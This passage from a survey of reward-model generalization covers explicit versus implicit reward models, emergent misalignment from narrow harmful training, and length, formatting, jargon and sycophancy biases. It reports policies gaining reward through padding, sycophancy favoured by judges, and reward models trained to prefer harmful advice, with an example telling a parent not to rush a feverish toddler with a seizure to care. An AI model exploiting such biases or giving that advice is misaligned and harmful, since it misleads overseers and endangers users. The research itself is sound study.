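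The gap also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

### How a verdict spreads in an explicit reward model

Suppose that the representations stay fixed and training changes only the head. After a comparison between a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, one step of gradient descent adds $\eta\, g\, (h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-))$ to the head. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $g$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong verdict. This is 0.5 when the two scores are tied and close to zero when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The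 score of any other text $(\bar x, \bar y)$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-) \big\rangle.$$

A comparison raises a text's score if the text's representation points in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. The formula doesn't require the text and the comparison to share a prompt, so a comparison on one prompt can change scores on any other.

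Take the earlier example in which only quality matters, and let quality and length be the two axes of the representation. The chosen answer is at (1, 1) and the rejected answer at (0, 0), so they differ by (1, 1). With $\eta = 0.1$ and the scores tied at the start, one step has these effects:

| Answer | (Quality, length) | Inner product with (1, 1) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 1) | 2 | +0.10 |
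| Rejected | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen, padded | (−1, 3) | 2 | +0.10 |
| Unseen, good and very short | (1, −2) | −1 | −0.05 |

Although the labeller chose correctly, the padded answer, the worst of the four, gains as much as the chosen answer, and the good short answer's score falls. A second correct comparison can undo this. If a labeller prefers a good answer at (1, 0) to a longer and worse one at (0, 1), the difference is (1, −1), and the next step lowers the padded answer's score by 0.20.

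In a real model the base model supplies the axes, so two base models can spread the same verdict in different directions.

Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed to keep the formula readable. When training changes the whole network, the update has extra terms that depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret.

### Why an implicit reward model depends on shared words

An implicit reward model can change a score only by changing the probabilities of tokens. The last layer of a language model has a row of weights for each token, and the inner product of that row with the representation of the text so far determines how likely the token is to come next. Training on a chosen response moves the rows of its tokens towards the representations of the contexts where they occurred, and moves the rows of competing tokens away from them. The score therefore rises for an unseen answer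 that uses the same tokens in similar contexts, but it can fall for an answer that says the same thing with different tokens.

Suppose a chosen letter of condolence contains "I am so sorry", and that after "I am so" the model gives "sorry" a probability of 50%, "sad" 40% and one other word 10%. Razin and colleagues' formula has a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from the unseen response and one from the training response. For an unseen letter with the same opening, the coefficient is +0.42 if the letter continues with "sorry" and −0.48 if it continues with "sad". The chosen letter therefore lowers the score of a close paraphrase. The rejected response has the reverse effect on its own tokens and their competitors, but in different contexts, so the two effects need not cancel. An explicit reward model would probably represent the two letters almost identically and raise both scores.

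Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. They assume that the representations are fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of model can rank the whole training set correctly. With a small enough learning rate, both then reach perfect accuracy on the training data. But the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that were never training responses, however good its representations are. With one-token responses, each comparison changes only the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. All other rows keep their initial values, so any two unseen tokens remain tied.

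The explicit model's head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen response at least 1 point above its rival. The model is therefore guaranteed to end up ranking a pair correctly only if this separator does. If every training pair differs by (1, 1), the separator is (0.5, 0.5), and the explicit model prefers the padded answer to an ordinary one. An implicit model under the theorem's assumptions would leave the two tied, so in this case it is better not to generalise at all.

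Responses in real datasets are much longer, and nearly every common token occurs in some of them. The theorem therefore doesn't predict 50% accuracy in practice, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these wordings perfectly on the training and test prompts. When the researchers substituted new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but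 the implicit models were only 2.2% accurate on the training prompts and 1.9% on the test prompts.

An accuracy near 2% means that the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards, which is worse than guessing. Part of the reason may be that the word "My" opened only rejected responses in training, but only the responses that should have ranked higher in the test. If so, the models relied on tokens as the theory predicts, but their accuracy could be quite different with other paraphrases. The test used only two new wordings on each side.

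The larger experiments trained all the parameters of six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on ordinary datasets. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, and another from 1,000 comparisons of solutions in RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
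| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, answers paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
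| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

When the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, the explicit models did better, as the theory predicts. The gap was largest across the two mathematics datasets, where the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. When the subject changed, the implicit models often did as well or better. They scored higher on code after both kinds of training, and 22 points higher on RewardBench mathematics after training on general conversation.

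The theory doesn't explain the implicit models' successes, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work. Lin and colleagues' result also needs qualifying, because their datasets covered conversation, instructions and summaries but not code or mathematical reasoning. A developer who needs a reward for code can't assume that an explicit model will generalise better.

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit models. An implicit model can only give a correct answer a high reward by making that answer more probable, so it might have to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, which are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models distinguished valid from invalid cycles with 99.3% accuracy on new networks,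 slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a valid cycle when asked to write one. This is possible because a correct answer can become many times more probable and still be too rare to turn up in a sample.

### A preference for harmful advice

A training step spreads a wrong verdict the same way it spreads a right one. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) later looked for the same effect in explicit reward models.

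The researchers started from two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, that Liu and colleagues had trained on 26 million curated comparisons. They trained each a little further on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The answer labelled better says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the rejected one says a medical professional should see the child the same day. The harmful and sound answers were similar in length and number of hedging words. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so the reward models could not succeed by recognising one model's style.

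As a control, Puri and Prakash trained further copies on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled better. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, first on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice and then on 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions.

| Reward model and test | Before | Politeness pairs | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
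|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama-based, open-ended | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-based, advice | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-based, open-ended | 1.1% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 51.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% instead of 97.6% for the Llama-based model, but its figures for the eight areas average to 97.6%.)

The preference for harm was almost as strong outside the training area as inside it. After training on medical data, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the seven other areas, ranging from 55% on relationships to 100% on home safety.

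The labels in this experiment are extremely biased, which explains why the reward models favour harmful medical advice but not why they also favour harmful legal advice, since the new pairs contain no legal questions. A reward that favours harm only in medicine fits the 1,000 pairs as well as one that favours it everywhere. The 26 million earlier comparisons do distinguish the two, but they were no longer part of the training loss.

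The effect on open-ended questions was much weaker and very uneven. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs on a question about a husband and 68% on one about making a quick buck, but only 3% on one about historical figures. The first two questions are closer to requests for advice, so we would expect this pattern if a comparison most affects the scores of texts with similar representations.

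Studies of language models support that reading. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the base model's representations, before any harmful training. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network, and both choices make the correlation look stronger. But the same pattern appeared across many layers and was almost absent in the models' answers before the harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activations on a question before narrow training could predict how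 well it would behave on that question afterwards.

The format of training data matters as well as its content. When the first of these two studies changed only the format, between advice and code, the rate of harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average.

### What changed inside the reward models

Puri and Prakash found that the linear head turned by less than half a degree. Nearly all the change was in the representations, which Razin and colleagues hold fixed in their theory. The simple formula for the explicit update is therefore at best an analogy for this case, although one comparison still changes the scores of other texts through shared parameters.

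Training changed the representations in two ways. First, sound and harmful answers became much more alike at the position where the head reads them. In the Llama-based model, the angle between them shrank from 28 degrees to about 4. The answers also became more alike in the politeness control, where the sound answer's average lead fell from 37 points to 3, so this change comes from narrow training in general. Second, and only with harmful labels, the harmful answers rotated slightly closer to the head than the sound ones. The final difference was between 1.0 and 1.5 degrees, but the first change had left so little separation that this was enough to reverse the order.

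The control shows that narrow training alone doesn't produce a strong preference for harm, but it is imperfect because the politer answers were also 29% longer, had 37% more hedging words and were less specific. Hedging may account for part of the 9.5% in the table. The harmful answers in the test pairs contained more hedging words than the sound ones, and the control model's scores followed hedging more closely than the original model's had (a correlation of 0.26, up from 0.07). If so, a harmless preference for politeness spread to harmful advice because the politer answers also hedged more.

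A standard test would have missed most of the damage. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both scores are still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The Llama-based model's safety score fell by 7 to 11 points. The models had apparently learned to favour plausible bad advice, but not every kind of harm.

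### The comparison with language models

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, once by imitating the harmful answers and once with DPO. They then checked how often the model gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token.

| Language model | Before | Imitation | DPO | Reward model on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
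| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. Since DPO trains an implicit reward model, the result also seems to support Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit reward models generalise less.

The measure can't settle either point because it leaves out the reference model. Suppose two answers have equal length, and DPO changes the average log-probability per token from −1.0 to −1.2 for the sound answer and from −1.5 to −1.3 for the harmful one. The sound answer is still more probable, so the measure counts this pair as a preference for the sound answer. But DPO has made the sound answer less probable than it was and the harmful one more probable, so the implicit reward now favours the harmful answer. A fair comparison of the two kinds of reward model would require scoring the DPO models by their implicit reward.

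A model's scores also don't always match its behaviour. The language models trained by imitation gave harmful answers to between 1.2% and 8% of the open-ended questions. The DPO-trained model gave none in 800 attempts, even though the Llama version assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in most test pairs. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on their altered reward models, so how much harmful text such a policy would write is unknown. They also ran most configurations only once, and both of their starting reward models came from the same laboratory.

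The amount of training may matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed 12 open language models through narrow harmful training and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping early often avoided it. It is unclear whether this works for reward models. Puri and Prakash examined theirs after 10 of 63 steps, before the preference for harm was established even in the training area.

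### When trainers want the preference to spread

If labellers prefer tactful letters of condolence, a developer will want the reward model to value tact in letters of apology as well. That requires the same kind of generalisation that spread the preference for harmful advice from medicine to law. In both cases the comparisons fit a narrow reward and a broad one equally well, so they don't indicate which one the developer wants.

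Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, produced a beneficial version of the effect in language models. They started with a Mistral model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 1,000 demonstrations, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had written the safe answers by following a short list of ethical principles. The trained models became safer across all categories, including some that the researchers had removed from the training data. Even the least successful version gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often. But the test consists of harmful requests, so a model that had merely learned to refuse more often would also do well.

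Del Pinal and colleagues compared four lists of principles and found that the best list depended on how far the training had to generalize. The safest model came from a list based on virtue ethics when the demonstrations covered all categories, and from a list based on consequentialism when they covered only harassment.

For reward models, the clearest examples involve translation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons in one language and used them to train policies in others. People preferred these policies to untrained ones in up to about 70% of cases, and a reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also reports that reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average on a multilingual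 benchmark than models trained in the language of the test. The transfer is rarely complete. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, translating the answers into French cut the explicit models' lead over guessing from 25 points to 14.

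## Length

Researchers have studied length longer than any other confound, and it is easy to measure because a program can count tokens. In the examples so far, quality and length rose together in the comparisons, so the learned reward could favour a padded answer. Experiments from 2023 found something similar in real reward models, although the cause is harder to establish than the correlation.

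### Longer answers after training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models and policies from Llama 7B on three helpfulness datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between two answers to an open-ended question. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and upvotes determine which answer counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the one whose prompt asked for something like an unhelpful reply was always labeled worse.

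For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses and correlated their rewards with their lengths. To find out how much of the policy's gain in reward came from length, they sorted its outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
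| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from longer outputs. That estimate is rough, because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share of the gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share was probably higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit when training began.

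The first two rows help interpret the correlations. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, and the reward model was right only 61.5% of the time. A high correlation can mean that length strongly affects the reward, or that the reward model has learned little else. Singhal and colleagues found signs of the latter when they tracked individual training pairs. The reward models stayed unsure about most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

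Whether reward rises or falls with length depends on the data. The same researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are usually short.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that reads nothing but the token count:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

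The reward is highest when the response is exactly $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often each method's outputs beat those of the starting policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

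The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may favor long answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and did no better than the starting policy, while the length-only policy averaged 118 and beat it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive. If so, a reward for length can produce better answers without measuring quality, and a win rate over the starting policy is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people want.

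### What failed to break the link

Four changes to the policy's training made its outputs shorter in most cases where training worked, but never as short as the starting policy's. These were a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty, and dropping overlong outputs from training. The last two often stopped the reward from rising. None of the four produced a policy that beat the one from standard training.

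Changing the reward model's data had larger effects. Length balancing discards comparisons until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every length difference. This cut the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of the time against those from standard training.

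Another change added pairs that rank a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the RLCD policy wrote even longer replies than before.

### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Fein and colleagues measured length bias in five reward models. One is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and the other four are recent models whose developers tried to prevent a preference for length. The researchers had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answer. They checked how often each version scored above an incorrect solution of ordinary length.

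| Reward model | Correlation with length, RewardBench 2 | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward length. It can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones on these problems, but it gives padded solutions higher rewards. The four newer models penalize padding and often rank a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. Yet all five models give longer responses higher rewards on RewardBench 2. A reward model can therefore penalize padding, at least in mathematics, even when its rewards correlate positively with length across ordinary text.

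Part of the correlation also comes from mixing prompts. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation for the five models on requests from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Its average size was 0.32 when they pooled all responses, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The smaller figure is more relevant to training because a policy chooses among responses to one prompt. The comparable figures in 2023 were 0.55 to 0.72, though for other prompts and policies.

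Reward models can also have a small preference for longer answers when the texts are short. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model preferred the longer candidate in a test of utilitarian judgement, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

### Three explanations

Label noise, labelling bias and an identifiability failure could each produce a reward that follows length, but they make different predictions.

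| | Cleaner or more labels | Two versions with the same content | New pairs that separate length from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The pull of length weakens | People have no consistent preference | No special benefit |
| Labelling bias | The pull stays | People prefer the longer one | The pull stays if the same people judge |
| Identifiability failure | The pull stays, or fades slowly if some pairs already separate the two | People are indifferent, but the reward model is not | The pull goes |

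Label noise alone is the weakest explanation for length bias, because random flips shrink the weights on quality and length without changing the balance between them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models' predictions moved towards 50%, as expected if the weights shrink. Larger datasets often brought no improvement on a general benchmark.

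Label noise can still worsen an existing bias toward length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in the HH-RLHF dataset. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about quality or length, so the ordering by length must come from the model's inductive bias or from chance patterns in the data. The reward seems to depend more on length when the labels contain little information about quality. The original labels were already noisy and Wu only added noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much cleaner labels would reduce the original correlation of 0.16.

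There is plenty of evidence that people favour longer answers, but it is hard to tell whether this reflects labelling bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, found that human raters slightly favoured the longer of two answers, a little more than language models did. The language models chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it had 40 to 100 extra words. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar preference in GPT-4 on creative tasks, but notes that the longer answers may have been better. A test of labelling bias needs pairs of answers with the same content, and neither result comes from such pairs.

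### Rewriting answers to change only their length

Counterfactual pairs can at least show how a reward model's score changes when an answer's length changes but its content stays the same. Such pairs are hard to make because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or tidy its layout, and those changes will affect the reward too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrite each answer twice to cancel the side effects of rewriting. They ask GPT-4o to lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result, and they compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. GPT-4o tidies the text in both rewrites, so the effect of the tidying cancels on average. This works if the side effects don't depend on whether GPT-4o is lengthening or shortening the answer, and if they add to the reward separately from length.

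The double-rewrite method was tested on film reviews, with typos added only to those that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening so that it no longer started with a vowel, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite alone would attribute the 2-point rise to the opening letter. GPT-4o then restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening letter has no effect.

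For several leading reward models of the time, this method found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of such comparisons. But their result is an average over existing answers, so a policy that searches for high scores could still find kinds of padding that raise its score.

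Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, found a larger effect in a weaker reward model with 3 billion parameters. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini produce versions with the same meaning but a different length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of these versions reversed the reward model's preference. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary data, since they selected pairs where length and preference already agreed, and single rewrites have the side effects that Reber and colleagues describe.

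They then trained the reward model further on 412,000 new pairs. Some pairs contained two answers matched in length by rewriting, and others contained an answer and a version of it with similar length but worse content. On real pairs where people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. A policy trained on the new reward wrote answers about half as long, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%.

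Pairs that separate length from quality changed the reward where ordinary pairs had not, as an identifiability failure predicts. But the new labels assumed that length should not count. When shortening an answer made the reward model prefer its rival, Kim and colleagues labelled the rival as better. Such labels would reduce the model's preference for length whether it came from a gap in the data or from a real human taste for longer answers. And 49% is still no better than guessing, so the reward model had lost most of its preference for length without learning to recognise when the shorter answer was better.

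### When the longer answer is better

One objection to all of these corrections is that length is often part of quality. An explanation that covers more cases or gives an example needs more words. Longer responses can also score higher when the scoring doesn't use learned preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment that scored responses against written criteria, with 90% of the weight on criteria that required something to be present. Responses that met more of those criteria tended to be longer.

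Length balancing does not account for this. Suppose labellers care only about quality, and every pair has a length difference of 1. The longer answer is better by 1 in three quarters of pairs and worse by 1 in the rest, so it wins 62% of the time, much as in the real datasets. Unlimited comparisons would correctly give length a weight of zero, because the longer answer is better in some pairs and worse in others. Balancing discards pairs that the longer answer won until it wins only half of those left. This multiplies its odds of winning by 0.625 in both kinds of pair, which lowers the log-odds by 0.47. A reward model that fits the balanced data exactly has the right weight on quality but a weight of −0.47 on length, so it penalises length even though the labellers did not.

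*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured the downside on WebGPT. It compared balancing with ODIN, Chen and colleagues' design, which puts two output heads on one reward model. One head learns to track length, and the other learns to score quality without correlating with length. Developers discard the length head before they train the policy. Bu and colleagues' own model keeps the length head and adds a third component that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. For example, someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot.

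| | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Bu and colleagues' model | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing and ODIN removed the correlation but more than doubled the errors in the last column. Bu and colleagues sorted these pairs only by which answer won. They call them length-sensitive, meaning that the prompt called for a longer answer, but a long answer can win for other reasons. Any correction that reduces a reward model's preference for length will make it misjudge some of these pairs, so the increase is partly built into the measure. Two other results are better evidence of harm. Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points,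 and both methods now made more errors when the longer answer was right than when the shorter one was, as we would expect if they had overcorrected.

The balanced model's policy also did worse than the standard one. GPT-4o preferred it in 25% of cases and the standard policy in 45%. The policy from Bu and colleagues' model won 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 28%. Their reward model was less consistent in four further tests, on two other datasets and with two other base models. It was more accurate than the standard reward model in one test and slightly less accurate in three.

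### Removing a direction for length

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. They took the internal representations of the padded and concise mathematics solutions and subtracted the average of the second group from the average of the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of every representation $h$ that lies along $p$. With a linear head $u$, the score becomes

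$$r_{\text{new}} = \langle u, h \rangle - \langle u, p \rangle \langle p, h \rangle.$$

If the head rewards verbosity, $\langle u, p \rangle$ is positive and verbose text loses reward. If the head penalises verbosity, verbose text gains.

This worked well on new mathematics problems. The AllenAI model ranked padded correct solutions above incorrect ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and DeBERTa no longer gave padded solutions an advantage. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

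On RewardBench 2, whose text is much more varied, the correction's effect on the correlation between reward and length depended on the model. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but the AllenAI model's rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The AllenAI model had penalised verbosity in mathematics, so the correction added reward to long responses, which already scored higher on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues see the rise as undoing an overcorrection. It could equally be a new error, because we can't tell from the correlation how much of the original 0.37 came from longer responses being better. The model's accuracy on the benchmark showed no improvement, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%.

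For general requests, they therefore fitted a new direction on AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each. These responses also differ in content, so the direction may partly reflect quality. On other AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Selecting the best of 64 responses with the corrected scores gave better results for four of the five reward models, after adjusting for length. The exception was again the AllenAI model, whose new selections won 46% of the time against its old ones.

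Other methods estimate how reward varies with length and subtract the estimated effect from the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve, since the relation may not be linear. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method by Huang and colleagues that makes one adjustment for all prompts. It cut the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 but slightly raised the average correlation within prompts, to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

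## Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Longer answers usually contain more bold text, headings and lists, so data that can't isolate the effect of length can't isolate the effects of formatting either. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured the overlap between length and formatting in 137,113 votes from the French government's site for comparing language models. For each formatting feature, they estimated how much a response's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of that feature than the other response, controlling for which models wrote the two.

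| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language measures too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. Lists lose nine tenths of their apparent effect once the other features are accounted for. Bold text keeps about two fifths, but the remaining effect could reflect better content, since a language model that writes better answers may also organise them better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the effect of formatting from that of content would take an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed.

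### The same answer with more or less of one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on people and reward models. It covers length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). In its example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

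GPT-4o made 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature, using Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method. It answered a prompt, rewrote the answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less of it. The two rewrites form the pair. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Arena users, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were research questions about language processing.

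Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four features, the judges were paid participants from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it needed expert knowledge. Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama and ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four were trained on the same Skywork collection of nearly 80,000 comparisons.

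| Feature | People chose the version with more | Reward models chose it | Reward model in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| List structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | about 15% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | less than half the time | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often | 41% |

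The average conflict was 39.4%, which is the basis for the length limit. Three commercial language models prompted to act as judges favored sycophantic responses much more often than the reward models did, choosing the agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the verdicts. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These averages make the disagreement look more general than it is. If the two versions appear in random order, a feature that wins 89.5% of pairs, as list structure did, has a correlation of about 0.79. List structure alone may therefore account for nearly half of the +0.36, and people liked lists too. People and reward models clearly had opposite preferences only on length and vagueness. With jargon, people rejected the technical version four times in five, while the reward models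 were close to indifferent.

The conflict rates should also be compared with the rates expected by chance. If people choose jargon 20.9% of the time and reward models independently choose it 47.5% of the time, they will differ on 49% of pairs. The measured rate was no lower than this, so the models apparently could not predict which technical answers people would accept. For list structure, the expected conflict rate is 19%, so most of the agreement on lists comes from people and models both tending to choose them.

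### Why random errors are an unlikely cause

Random label errors pull a preference towards 50% but don't reverse it. They could therefore make a reward model score padded text as highly as concise text, but not higher. Chance can also skew a finite dataset, but even if only 2,000 training pairs differed in some feature, it would typically move the split by only about 1 percentage point.

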